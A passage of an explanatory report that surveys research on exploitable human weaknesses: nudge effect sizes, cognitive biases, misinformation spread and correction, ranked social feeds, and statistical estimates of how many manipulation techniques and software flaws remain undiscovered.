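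The reanalysis, whose title is easy to misread, was inconclusive about nudges as a whole, because the data were about equally likely whether or not there was an average effect. It found strong evidence against an average effect for nudges that supply information, but was inconclusive about those that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, got averages between −0.01 and 0.08 using three other corrections. They argue that the average matters less than the large variation between nudges, and that defaults are one of the few kinds that can be expected to work consistently. This fits the evidence on dark patterns, where the pre-ticked box, a type of default, was effective enough that Europe's highest court had to rule on it.

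Two more recent papers suggest that the size of the bias is uncertain. *A frequentist local false discovery rate* (2025) applies a stricter test, which allows for selective publication, to nudge results that had already passed the usual threshold for significance. It estimates that about 32% of the results that barely pass the stricter test are false positives. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (Cai, Pernoud and Xu, 2026) finds that p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until the result is significant, may have canceled up to 54% of the bias from selective publication. This can happen because small adjustments mostly bring in results that just missed the threshold. Suppose journals publish only estimates of at least 4.4 points. Without p-hacking, they publish only the lucky trials, some with estimates of 7 or 8. If researchers also push estimates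 of 4.0 up to 4.4, the published average falls, although each adjusted result is less trustworthy.

The nudge units' complete records are the best guide to the average effect because they need no such correction. They show a real but small effect, which may be even smaller for a swindler. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, cites evidence that a nudge works just as well when people know about it, but that its effect depends on whether they already wanted the option it favors. Most people who receive a reminder about a vaccine or a pension have some wish to act on it, whereas an exploit has to work on people who would be better off refusing. Even so, an effect of 1.4 percentage points on a million people is 14,000 people, which is enough for anyone who can send messages almost for free.

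### Whether many biases are really one

Researchers can also shorten the list of weaknesses by showing that several biases have the same cause. In *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, Oeberst and Imhoff (2023) propose that 17 biases each combine a basic belief with *belief-consistent processing*. This is the tendency, also called confirmation bias, to seek, interpret and remember information in ways that fit existing beliefs.

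"Toward Parsimony in Bias Research" (2023) traces 17 biases to six beliefs. One is "I make correct assessments of the world". People who hold this belief tend to conclude that anyone who disagrees with them is biased, which is the *bias blind spot*. When they read a balanced news report that does not match their view, they tend to think the reporter is against them, which is the *hostile media bias*. Psychologists studied the two separately for years, but on this account they differ only in what the experimenter measured. The other five beliefs are that one's own experience is a reasonable reference point, that one is good, that one's group is a reasonable reference point, that one's group is good, and that people's character explains what happens to them.

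There is much evidence that people process information this way, even when they have no stake in the answer, but less evidence that nothing else is needed to explain the biases. Oeberst and Imhoff present the idea as a proposal for discussion and accept that other factors may strengthen or weaken each bias. The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams calls the theory a rough sketch but suspects it may have merit.

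Dan Simon and Stephen Read published a rival account in the same year. They argue that people try to make everything they are considering fit together. This can lead people to interpret new evidence to fit an old belief, but it can also lead them to change the belief to fit the evidence, as when a detective drops a first suspicion. Oeberst, Mischkowski and Imhoff (2025), in *Belief-Consistent Information Processing or Coherence-Based Reasoning*, reply that the two accounts are compatible, and that their own may describe the special case in which the belief is too strong to change. This predicts that stronger beliefs produce more bias and change less. The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers measure strength in different ways, such as by extremity or confidence. Oeberst and colleagues also describe an awkward result from a 2012 study, in which researchers secretly reversed some of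 people's answers to a political questionnaire and those people went on to defend views they had rejected minutes before.

The proposal has limited bearing on the supply of exploits. It replaces 17 biases with six beliefs and one process, which shortens the list by ten. But only seven of the 17 are among the biases left in the table, and loss aversion, anchoring and the pull of unpredictable rewards are not among the 17. However, the theory suggests that psychologists could keep naming biases indefinitely, by pairing each belief with a new thing to measure, without discovering another weakness.

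### How well experts predict what works

If psychologists understand these weaknesses well, they should be able to predict which messages will change behavior. *Megastudies* test this by comparing many interventions simultaneously on one large group of people. *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021) tested 54 four-week programs, designed by 30 scientists, to get 61,293 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. About 45% of the programs increased weekly gym visits, by between 9% and 27%, but only 8% had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended. The best program paid a small bonus for coming back after a missed workout. Outside judges who read descriptions of the programs could not predict which would do best.

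Milkman, Gandhi and colleagues (2022) sent 22 different text messages about flu shots to customers of Walmart's pharmacies, in a trial with nearly 690,000 people. On average, the messages raised the vaccination rate by about two percentage points. The message that worked best told people twice that a flu shot was waiting for them. Neither experts nor members of the public had expected it to be the most effective.

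Experts do better when they predict only an average. DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the nudge units' results. The median guess was 4 points, nearly three times the true figure of 1.4, probably because the forecasters knew the published studies. People who ran nudges for a living guessed 1.95. People seem to learn how small effects are from experience with unpublished failures, but there is little sign that they also learn which message will succeed.

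A falling number of discoveries may not mean that few techniques remain, because psychologists have mostly tested ideas that seemed promising to them. If they cannot pick the best of 54 programs, they have probably also passed over some techniques that would have worked. A search that tries many options without judging them first could find those.

### The net rate of discovery

Removing biases that failed to hold up and merging those that overlap lowers the count of weaknesses but doesn't change the pattern of discovery over time. The table below uses the corrected dates and leaves out the backfire effect, which later experiments mostly failed to reproduce. It also leaves out the hot-hand fallacy, the supposed mistake of seeing streaks in basketball, because Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo showed in 2018 that the original analysis had a statistical error and that players' streaks were partly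 real. If Oeberst and Imhoff are right, their seven biases are forms of confirmation bias, and the table counts them that way.

| Decade | Weaknesses described | After failures and mergers | Compliance techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| 1970s | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| 1980s | 15 | 13 | 1 |
| 1990s | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| 2000s | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 2010s | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Psychologists described slightly more than one usable weakness a year in the 1970s and 1980s, and about one every two years in the 2000s. The figures for the 2010s are too low because people who compile lists of these weaknesses are slow to add recent work. That delay is less likely to explain the earlier decline, since twenty years should be long enough for a bias described in 2003 to become known. There are too few compliance techniques to show a trend.

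The dates in both lists are when researchers described each entry. Dating by first use would move most of them back by decades or centuries. A few of the later entries are more likely to have been new to everyone. Swindlers have long known that people hate to lose money, but it is less clear that any had noticed that people are reluctant to break a large bill, which marketing researchers described in 2009.

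## Misinformation in the laboratory and in observed spread

Most compliance techniques that psychologists have tested work on one person at a time. A falsehood can also travel from person to person, so researchers can study it both in the laboratory and as it spreads through a population.

### From wartime rumors to repeated statements

Systematic research on rumors began during the Second World War, when governments worried about morale. The psychologist Robert Knapp sorted 1,089 rumors that Americans were telling in September 1942. About two-thirds expressed hostility toward groups such as allies or minorities, a quarter expressed fear, and 2% expressed wishes.

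Gordon Allport and Leo Postman then studied how rumors change. One person described a picture to someone who had not seen it, that person described it to a third, and so on through six or seven people. About 70% of the details disappeared within five or six retellings, and the rest changed toward what people expected. One picture showed a white man on a subway train holding a razor while talking to a Black man. In more than half of the experiments with this picture, someone at some stage said that the Black man held the razor. Allport and Postman also proposed that the amount of rumor depends on a subject's importance multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence, so a rumor needs both. They did not test this formula numerically.

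Army researchers showed soldiers a propaganda film and found that, on some questions, the soldiers' opinions had moved further toward the film's message after nine weeks than after five days. This may have been because the soldiers had forgotten where they got the idea. Later researchers found this *sleeper effect* very hard to reproduce.

The effect of repetition has held up much better. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had college students rate how certain they were that each of 60 plausible but obscure statements was true. The students did this three times, two weeks apart, with some statements repeated each time. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether they were true or false, while ratings of the others did not change. This is called the *illusory truth effect*. The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement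 easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

*A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* notes that people have used repetition to persuade in politics and advertising for centuries, and cites the French writer Gustave Le Bon, whose book on crowds appeared in 1895. The first experiment came in 1977, at least 80 years after persuaders began using repetition, and probably much longer.

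Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the inflated results of small studies, they found that repetition raised the perceived truth of statements by an average of 0.37 standard deviations. The effect was 0.41 for trivia and similar statements but only 0.17 for news headlines, perhaps because people read headlines more warily. Knowledge offers limited protection. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports the effect among people who accept the science. It is less clear whether repetition can make absurd claims believable. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, cite experiments in which it made highly implausible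 statements seem truer, while Ye and colleagues cite others in which it did not reliably do so.

### Corrections that only partly work

Misinformation often keeps some influence on people's reasoning after it has been corrected. In a 1988 experiment by A.L. Wilkes and M. Leatherbarrow, people read messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the thick smoke. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert showed in 1994 that a correction works better if it supplies another cause, such as arson, because readers can then replace the explanation they were told to discard.

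In 2020, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined the results of 32 studies, which had 6,527 participants in total. Corrections removed most of the misinformation's effect, but a small part remained. Slanderers have long relied on this. In 1623 Francis Bacon quoted a saying that if you slander boldly, something always sticks.

The *backfire effect*, in which a correction strengthens the false belief, would be more useful to a manipulator. In 2005 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave 130 students a mock news article that quoted President George W. Bush implying that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Some students also read the official finding that it had none. Among conservatives, those who read the correction believed more firmly that Iraq had the weapons than those who did not. A propagandist could exploit this by telling a lie so outrageous that journalists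 felt obliged to correct it.

Later experiments did not reproduce the result. *Processing political misinformation* recounts that when Nyhan and Reifler ran a version of the experiment in 2006, the correction moved conservatives toward the correct belief. That paper's own two experiments also found no backfire. In the largest test, published in 2019, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tried corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 people and could not reliably produce a backfire on any issue. Yet *Nudges in a post-truth world*, written before that test, said that researchers had documented the effect many times.

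A second kind of backfire supposedly came from familiarity, since a correction has to repeat the myth. Communicators were often advised not to mention the myth. But according to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, the only clear demonstration came from an unpublished manuscript about a leaflet on flu vaccines. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* reports a failure to replicate a later experiment of this kind, and points out that studies that measure belief with a single question are unreliable and more likely to show backfire by chance.

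### True and false news on Twitter

The best-known study of how falsehoods spread is *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018). It followed about 126,000 *cascades* (an original tweet and all its retweets) from 2006 to 2017. About 3 million people took part. Six fact-checking organizations had judged the claims, and they agreed with each other at least 95% of the time.

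Vosoughi and colleagues found that true claims on Twitter rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True claims also took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. The people who spread false claims had fewer followers, so their popularity did not explain the difference. After adjusting for follower counts and similar factors, the study estimated that a false claim was 70% more likely to be retweeted than a true one.

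A difference of that size can compound as a story spreads. Suppose each person who shares a true story prompts 0.5 further shares on average. The expected total, counting the first share, is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2. If each share of a false story prompts 70% more, or 0.85, the total is 1/(1 − 0.85), or about 6.7. A 70% difference at each step can therefore more than triple the size of the cascade.

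The original study also reported that false news traveled in longer chains and spread more widely at each step. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), by Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander, compared true and false cascades of equal size and found that these differences almost entirely disappeared. If a true story and a false one both reach 100 people, their cascades have nearly the same shape. The differences arise because false news is more infectious, for reasons that remain unclear, according to Stanford University's *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021).

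Novelty is one possible reason. The false claims differed more than the true ones from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media* found more negative language in the false rumors. But curiosity and disgust are not new weaknesses, and neither study varied a story's novelty or emotion to test whether people would share it more.

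Fact-checkers mostly examine claims that someone already doubts, so the true stories in the sample may differ from ordinary news. Platforms also don't record whose share led each user to a post. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) shows that reconstructing the paths posts took substantially changes which users appear influential.

### Weaknesses that appear only in groups

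Groups can go wrong even when each member reasons well. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described an *information cascade*, in which people decide one after another whether a claim is true. Each person has a private clue that is right two times in three, and can see what earlier people decided. If the first two agree, the third person should follow them even if their own clue disagrees, because two clues outweigh one, and everyone after that should do the same.

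If people rely on their own clue whenever the earlier decisions are evenly split, the group settles on the wrong answer 20% of the time. A person deciding alone is wrong more often, 33% of the time, but in a group everyone shares the same error. The group is also much easier to manipulate, because two fake accounts that answer first can lead every later person to the wrong answer, even if they all reason correctly. Real people are harder to fool because they tend to trust their own clue more than people in the model do.

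In 2013 Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor reported a similar but weaker effect in a field experiment. They added one fake vote to some of 101,281 comments on a news website. A fake upvote raised a comment's final score by 25% on average, while a fake downvote had no lasting effect because other users corrected it. A manipulator could thus exploit the group's tendency to follow praise, but not its response to criticism.

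### Experiments on ranked feeds

Most large platforms now rank posts by *engagement*, meaning how likely a user is to click, like, share or reply, instead of showing them in order of time. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) examined the ranking code that X, formerly Twitter, published in 2023. For each post, the system multiplies the predicted chance of a reply by 13.5, of a retweet by 1.0 and of a like by 0.5, then adds the results to several other terms. A 2% chance of a reply therefore adds 0.27 to a post's score, as much as a 12% chance of a retweet and a 30% chance of a like combined.

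One-click reactions can therefore make up for a lack of discussion, which helps unreliable sources. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies accounted for 33% of the engagement with low-credibility tweets and 46% with high-credibility ones. In a simulation, changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility tweets, but holding back posts unlikely to draw replies worked better.

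But Li and Gao treat a reply as a sign of thought, though many replies are angry. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* describes a possible loop in which Democrats reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm shows them more such posts as a result. Nobody has tested whether the replies cause the increase. If they do, a rule that rewards replies could also reward provocation.

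*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that ranking works against users' wishes. The researchers asked 806 Twitter users about tweets from their ranked feed and from a chronological one. The ranked political tweets expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger, and users said they wanted such tweets less. Across all topics, users slightly preferred the ranked tweets, so the mismatch was specific to politics.

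It is harder to show that a feed changes minds. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. More recent teams have worked without the platforms' help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024) and Stray, Baker and colleagues (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026) used browser extensions to rearrange posts. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) paid people to use one of X's two existing feeds.

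| Experiment | Users | Change to the feed | Time | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and academics | over 20,000 on each platform | chronological order | 3 months | no detectable change in political attitudes |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | fewer or more hostile political posts | 7 days | feelings toward the other party 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | ranking switched on or off | 7 weeks | more conservative views when switched on, no change when switched off |
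| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | five less divisive rankings | 6 months | gap in feelings between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

The degrees are points on a scale from 0 to 100. An effect of two degrees is small, but Piccardi and colleagues calculate that hostility between American parties has recently taken about three years to rise by that much. The data are compatible with an effect anywhere from almost nothing to four degrees. Stray and colleagues tested ten outcomes and found significant changes in three. They could not alter feeds on phones, so a platform that made the same changes everywhere might see a larger effect.

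In the X experiment, people who moved to the ranked feed began following conservative activists and kept following them afterwards, which could explain why switching off an algorithm may have no effect. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to choose Republican policy priorities and 7.4 points more likely to view Ukraine's president unfavorably. These estimates are based on only about 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed. Neither party loyalty nor hostility between parties changed, and the University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues may change faster than political identity.

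Feeds also differ by platform and over time. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 experiments with artificial accounts, in which TikTok treated Democratic and Republican accounts differently. Experiments with artificial accounts can measure what a feed shows, but not whether it persuades anyone.

### New weaknesses or old ones amplified

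Someone who thinks ranked feeds revealed new weaknesses can point to the feedback loops. A newspaper editor in 1950 could print an infuriating article, but could not see which readers it infuriated and send each of them another. The urge to answer back and the habit of leaving a follow list alone were of little use to publishers until software could measure them for each person. That habit then turned a few weeks of ranked posts into lasting exposure. In an information cascade, the weakness belongs to the group, so psychologists who tested people separately could not have found it.

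One argument that platforms amplify old exploits is that feeds select for anger, hostility to outsiders and surprise, which also sold newspapers in the 19th century. Most of the rumors that Knapp collected in 1942 were hostile. *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* reviews evidence that the order of search results can sway opinions, but candidates had long wanted to be first on the ballot for a similar reason. False accounts also have a precedent. Theaters in 19th-century Paris hired people to clap, which exploited the herd principle that Stajano and Wilson found in street scams.

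The second case is stronger if a weakness must be a feature of individual judgment, attention or motivation. The urge to argue and the tendency to leave settings as they are are both old, but the technique for exploiting them has changed. A ranked feed can find people prone to a reaction and provoke it again at almost no cost. In that sense, the feedback loops count as new exploits if further experiments confirm them.

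Even the evidence that coordinated false accounts amplify misinformation is mixed. Vosoughi and colleagues found that automated accounts sped up true and false news equally. *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election* found that automated accounts spreading fake news were much more active than those spreading other news, but this doesn't show that they had more influence. Prominent people may have more influence than automated accounts. *Beyond the "Truth"* (2026), a study of election rumors on Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, cites experiments in which ordinary Republicans became more receptive to a rumor when Republican politicians endorsed it.

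### Resistance to mass persuasion

Most people see little false news. Nir Grinberg and colleagues matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to American voter records and found that, during the 2016 election, 1% of these people accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources, and 0.1% accounted for nearly 80% of the sharing. Gregory Eady and colleagues studied nearly 1,500 users and found that 1% received 70% of the exposure to Russian influence accounts. They found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

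Mass persuasion by legitimate campaigns is also difficult. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign mail, calls and visits in American general elections. Their best estimate of the average effect on whom people voted for was zero. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier cites such findings to argue that people are much less gullible than many fear. Chatbots that argue for conspiracy theories may be a harder test of this claim because they can answer objections.

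These findings are compatible with the results on repetition. In the laboratory, every participant sees the false statement twice, whereas most Twitter users may never see it once. Repetition also increases belief in true statements about as much as in false ones, so for people who mainly follow ordinary news, it mostly strengthens belief in true claims. The people at greatest risk are the small group who see the same falsehoods day after day, and many of them chose their sources because they already agreed with them.

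A manipulator can succeed by persuading only a small share of a population. One percent of 150 million voters is 1.5 million people, and a swindler selling a fake cure needs far fewer than that. Resistance to mass persuasion is therefore poor evidence that exploits aimed at susceptible people are rare.

### Whether prebunking blunts an exploit

*Prebunking* means warning people about a manipulation tactic before they encounter it. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues reported a trial with 22,632 YouTube users, some of whom saw a short video about a tactic such as emotional language or false dichotomies, which present two options as the only ones. Within a day, YouTube asked them to identify the tactic in an example.

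*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) reports that the video on false dichotomies had the strongest effect, with a Cohen's *h* of 0.13. Cohen's *h* measures the difference between two proportions. If half of the people would have answered correctly without the video, an *h* of 0.13 means that about 56% did so with it. The paper also simulated the effect on the sharing of misinformation on Twitter and found it small, even when assuming that the lesson would last a month and that better recognition of tactics would translate fully into less sharing.

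Recognizing a tactic may not help people tell truth from falsehood either. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalyzed trials of prebunking games and found that players mainly became more inclined to call news false, even when it was true.

The research on repetition also casts doubt on general warnings. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect of repetition between studies that warned people some statements might be false and studies that did not. Asking people to judge each statement when they first saw it worked better: the effect was 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.42 when they did an unrelated task. This protection seems to fade after about two days.

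Specific information worked best. When people learned that a particular statement was false, or that its source was unreliable, repetition made them believe it less on average. Simple "false" labels had no reliable effect, but that finding is based on only five results. Someone also has to check a claim before people can be given specific information about it. The average false cascade on Twitter lasted about 150 hours, so a check that takes a week would usually come too late to stop it.

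## Statistical estimates of how many exploits remain

Ecologists estimate how many insect species a survey missed from how often it found each of the others. The larger the share of species it found only once, the more it probably missed by chance. Catalogues of dark patterns record enough repeat sightings to try the same method on exploits.

### Two estimators

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers search websites for dark patterns and make 150 records, each noting one type of pattern on one site. They find 40 types, 12 of them only once and 8 of them twice.

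*Chao1*, an estimator that the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984, uses the number of types seen once (f1) and twice (f2) to estimate how many the researchers never saw:

missing types = f1² / (2 × f2) = 12² / (2 × 8) = 9

The estimated total is 40 + 9 = 49.

For example, suppose there are 100 equally common types and researchers record each one twice on average. By chance, they will miss about 13.5 types, see about 27 once and about 27 twice. The formula gives 27² / (2 × 27) = 13.5, which is the number they missed. When some types are rarer than others, the formula underestimates how many are missing, so a Chao1 estimate is best read as a minimum.

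The *Good-Turing* estimator gives the estimated chance that the next record will be of a new type. It divides f1, the number of types recorded exactly once, by the number of records, n, so here the chance is 12/150, or 8%. If the 150 records were put in random order, the last would be of a new type only if its type appeared nowhere else, which is true of 12 of them.

### Trying the estimators on dark patterns

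Li and colleagues' catalogue of dark patterns lists the earlier works that named each type. It has 222 such listings across 67 of its 68 types, with 24 types named by only one work and seven by two. If each listing counts as a record, the Chao1 estimate is 108 types in total, and the next record has an 11% chance of naming a new type.

Small changes to the data change these figures a great deal. The merged catalogue by Gray and colleagues repeats older lists, so it should not count as a separate search. Another of the works, mostly about social platforms, is the only source for 12 types, including infinite scroll and pull-to-refresh. The table shows the estimates without each of these works. It also shows estimates from the eight lists that Mildner and colleagues put side by side, counting two entries as the same type only if their names match exactly.

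| Records used | Types | Seen once | Seen twice | Chao1 total | Chance next is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, all sources | 67 | 24 | 7 | 108 | 11% |
| Li and colleagues, without the merged catalogue | 67 | 30 | 12 | 105 | 17% |
| Li and colleagues, without the social-platform source | 55 | 12 | 7 | 65 | 6% |
| Mildner and colleagues, exact names | 66 | 63 | 3 | 728 | 91% |

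A calculation made before the social-platform source came out would have given an estimate of about ten more types, and that source alone added 12. The total of 728 arises because only "bait and switch", "privacy Zuckering" and "confirmshaming" appear under the same name in two lists, which makes nearly every entry look like a type that only one group has seen.

Li and colleagues' table may also leave out repeats. In the table, the social-platform source shares no types with any other work, although a study of social platforms would almost certainly have come across familiar designs. If the table lists only that source's new types, the 11% is too high.

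The estimates change again when we count examples instead of catalogue entries. The shopping-site crawl by Mathur and colleagues found 1,818 examples, which Li and colleagues sort into 14 types. Even the rarest type appeared five times, so both estimators put the number of missing types at zero. Di Geronimo and colleagues recorded ten minutes of use in each of 240 Android apps and found 1,782 examples of 18 types. Only one type appeared just once, so this search also looks nearly complete.

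Yet the two searches have only five types in common. Ecologists would use this overlap to make a new estimate of the total. The app search found 5 of the 14 types from the shops, or 36%. If it found the same share of all types, its 18 types would be 36% of a total of about 50. That is still fewer than the 68 that Li and colleagues list. A crawl that reads text on shopping sites can find nearly everything it is able to detect and still miss most dark patterns.

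### Copying, rare types and new channels

Both estimators assume that records are independent, but people who compile catalogues read each other's work. In the invented example, suppose that a new cataloguer copies three of the 12 types that had one record. Nine types now have one record and 11 have two, so the estimated total falls from 49 to 44. Fewer undiscovered types appear to remain, even though nobody has searched any further.

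Rare types cause a larger error. In the earlier example, 100 common types had two records each on average. If there are also 1,000 rare types, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing, the researchers will probably find one of them. The estimate of missing types then rises from 13.5 to about 15, while the true number missing is over 1,000. No formula can correct for this, because finding one rare type gives almost no information about how many others there are.

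This is a serious gap for exploits. A swindler could make a living from a technique that works only on recently bereaved people, or only on accountants in the last week of the tax year, even though it might never appear in a general catalogue.

The estimators also assume that the population of exploits stays the same during the search. A perfect estimate for websites in 2010 would have left out every exploit that touchscreens and chatbots later made possible. Separate estimates for each channel and period make more sense, but most catalogues are too small to divide.

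### Two models of added search effort

Forecasts about AI depend less on today's total than on how many more exploits a much larger search would find. There are two simple ways to model this.

In the first model, the stock of exploits is fixed, and each unit of effort finds the same fraction of those that remain. If searchers already know 90% of the stock, further effort can increase the number known by at most 10/90, or 11%. In the second model, the number of known exploits grows without limit as the square root of total effort, so ten times the effort gives √10, or about 3.2, times as many exploits.

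The table compares the two for an invented case in which 100 units of effort have found 90 exploits.

| Total effort | Found, fixed stock of 100 | Found, square-root growth |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 44 | 45 |
| 50 | 68 | 64 |
| 100 (today) | 90 | 90 |
| 200 | 99 | 127 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 285 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 900 |

The two models are almost identical up to the present, so a historian would struggle to choose between them even with good dates and a perfect measure of effort. Once effort rises tenfold, their predictions differ by a factor of nearly three. Discovery slows in both models, so a decline in discoveries per experiment does not show that few exploits remain.

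The share of known types with only one record is more informative. When records measure effort, the Good-Turing figure, f1/n, is also the slope of the discovery curve. On a square-root curve, that slope is always half the average number of types found per record so far, so half of all known types should have only one record. In the fixed-stock example, about 23 of the 90 known types, or roughly a quarter, should have only one record.

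In Li and colleagues' data, the share is 36%. It rises to 45% without the merged catalogue and falls to 22% without the social-platform source. The best available data on dark patterns can therefore fit either model, depending on which sources are included.

### Whether software flaws run out

Flaws are much better documented in software than in human psychology, because programmers keep old versions of their code and can often see when a flaw entered it. Researchers have used these records to test whether finding flaws reduces the number that remain.

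*Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004), the first such test, found little sign that it does. Rescorla used flaws from a US government database to study four programs separately: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. Fitted trend lines showed no statistically significant decline in reports for any of them as they aged. Rescorla also grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, and found a clear decline in reports of flaws from 1999 but not from 1997, 1998 or 2000.

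Combining all 1,391 usable software flaws did show a decline in the rate of discovery, with half of the supply found in about two and a half years. But that method exaggerates the decline, because a flaw in software released in 2000 could not be five years old when the data ended in 2003. Rescorla concluded that the rate might be constant. The evidence for that is also weak, because each of the four programs had only 39 to 111 known flaws, too few to detect a slow decline.

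In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD, an operating system where depletion was more likely to be visible because its developers had long made security a priority and had searched their code systematically. They traced 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years to the release that introduced them, and 87 were in the oldest code. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

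Ozment and Schechter then fitted a standard model of software reliability. They estimated that people were finding one old flaw every 20 days at the start and one every 42 days at the end, and that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws, leaving about 42. The drop in reports is convincing, but the 67.6% is much less so. Only one of the seven models they tried fitted acceptably. In its usual form, that model has a total that keeps growing, ever more slowly, without reaching a limit, so it is unclear what total the 67.6% refers to.

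Such forecasts can easily go wrong. Ozment's earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, analyzed a smaller set of OpenBSD flaws. The larger set showed that depletion started later and went more slowly than the paper had predicted.

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and found that the number of flaws per line of code had mostly kept falling. The web browser Firefox showed a similar pattern from 2011 to 2020. But newly written code was not reliably safer than older code, so developers were adding flaws while others removed them. The latest figures are probably too low, since a tenth of the OpenBSD flaws had gone unpatched for more than seven years. Lists of psychological biases probably also undercount those from recent decades.

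None of these studies measured how much effort went into looking for flaws. Ozment and Schechter note that reports of flaws don't record how many people were looking, for how long or how skillfully. Reports about the oldest code could have fallen because people lost interest in it. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that in the Mozilla project, which produces Firefox, the number of people fixing flaws rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. The extra workers might have found more flaws, or they might have joined because there were more flaws to fix.

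### The same model applied to psychology

Rescorla's main model assumes that every remaining flaw is equally likely to be found next, so discoveries fall by a constant proportion in each period. Discoveries of human weaknesses fit this pattern well from the 1980s to the 2000s. After corrections for failed replications and overlapping biases, the number of newly described weaknesses was 13 in the 1980s, eight in the 1990s and five in the 2000s, a fall of about 38% per decade.

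If the fall continued at that rate, about eight weaknesses would have been left to describe after 2009. The 48 described since 1960 would then be about 86% of the total, close to the fixed-stock example above.

This calculation is only an illustration, since almost any smooth curve will fit three numbers. The counts for the 1960s and 1970s, 11 in each decade, do not fit the pattern. The model also requires constant effort, but the number of psychologists grew. At most, the calculation estimates how many more weaknesses psychologists would have found if they had kept working as they did in the 1990s.

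### How often two people find the same flaw

Independent rediscovery is another way to estimate the total number of flaws. If two searchers keep finding the same ones, the total is probably small. Security researchers have studied this with *zero-days*, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker.

The best-known data come from Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), published by the research organization RAND. It uses records of more than 200 zero-days from a private group that found such flaws and kept them secret. The flaws stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017).

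In one private group's collection of secret software flaws, the chance that someone else would find and disclose a given flaw within a year was 5.7%. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the chance was under 1% for the first 90 days, while 40% of the flaws became public over the whole life of the collection. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the period chosen. The collection may also be unusual, since a group that sells or uses secret flaws has reason to look where others don't.

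In slides for the 2017 Black Hat security conference, Ablon gave two possible explanations for a low rate of rediscovery. Flaws may be so plentiful that searchers seldom find the same one, or so hard to find that few people find them. If two people each find ten flaws in a pool of 1,000, the chance that they have a flaw in common is about one in ten. The chance is about the same if they each find one flaw in a pool of ten. We can use rediscovery rates to distinguish a large pool from a small one only if we know how much searching people did.

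People seem to rediscover human weaknesses much more often. Lists drawn from salespeople, street tricks and postal scams largely agree, which suggests that there are few weaknesses, or at least few that are easy to find. But some of the agreement may come from copying rather than independent discovery.

### Flaws that AI found

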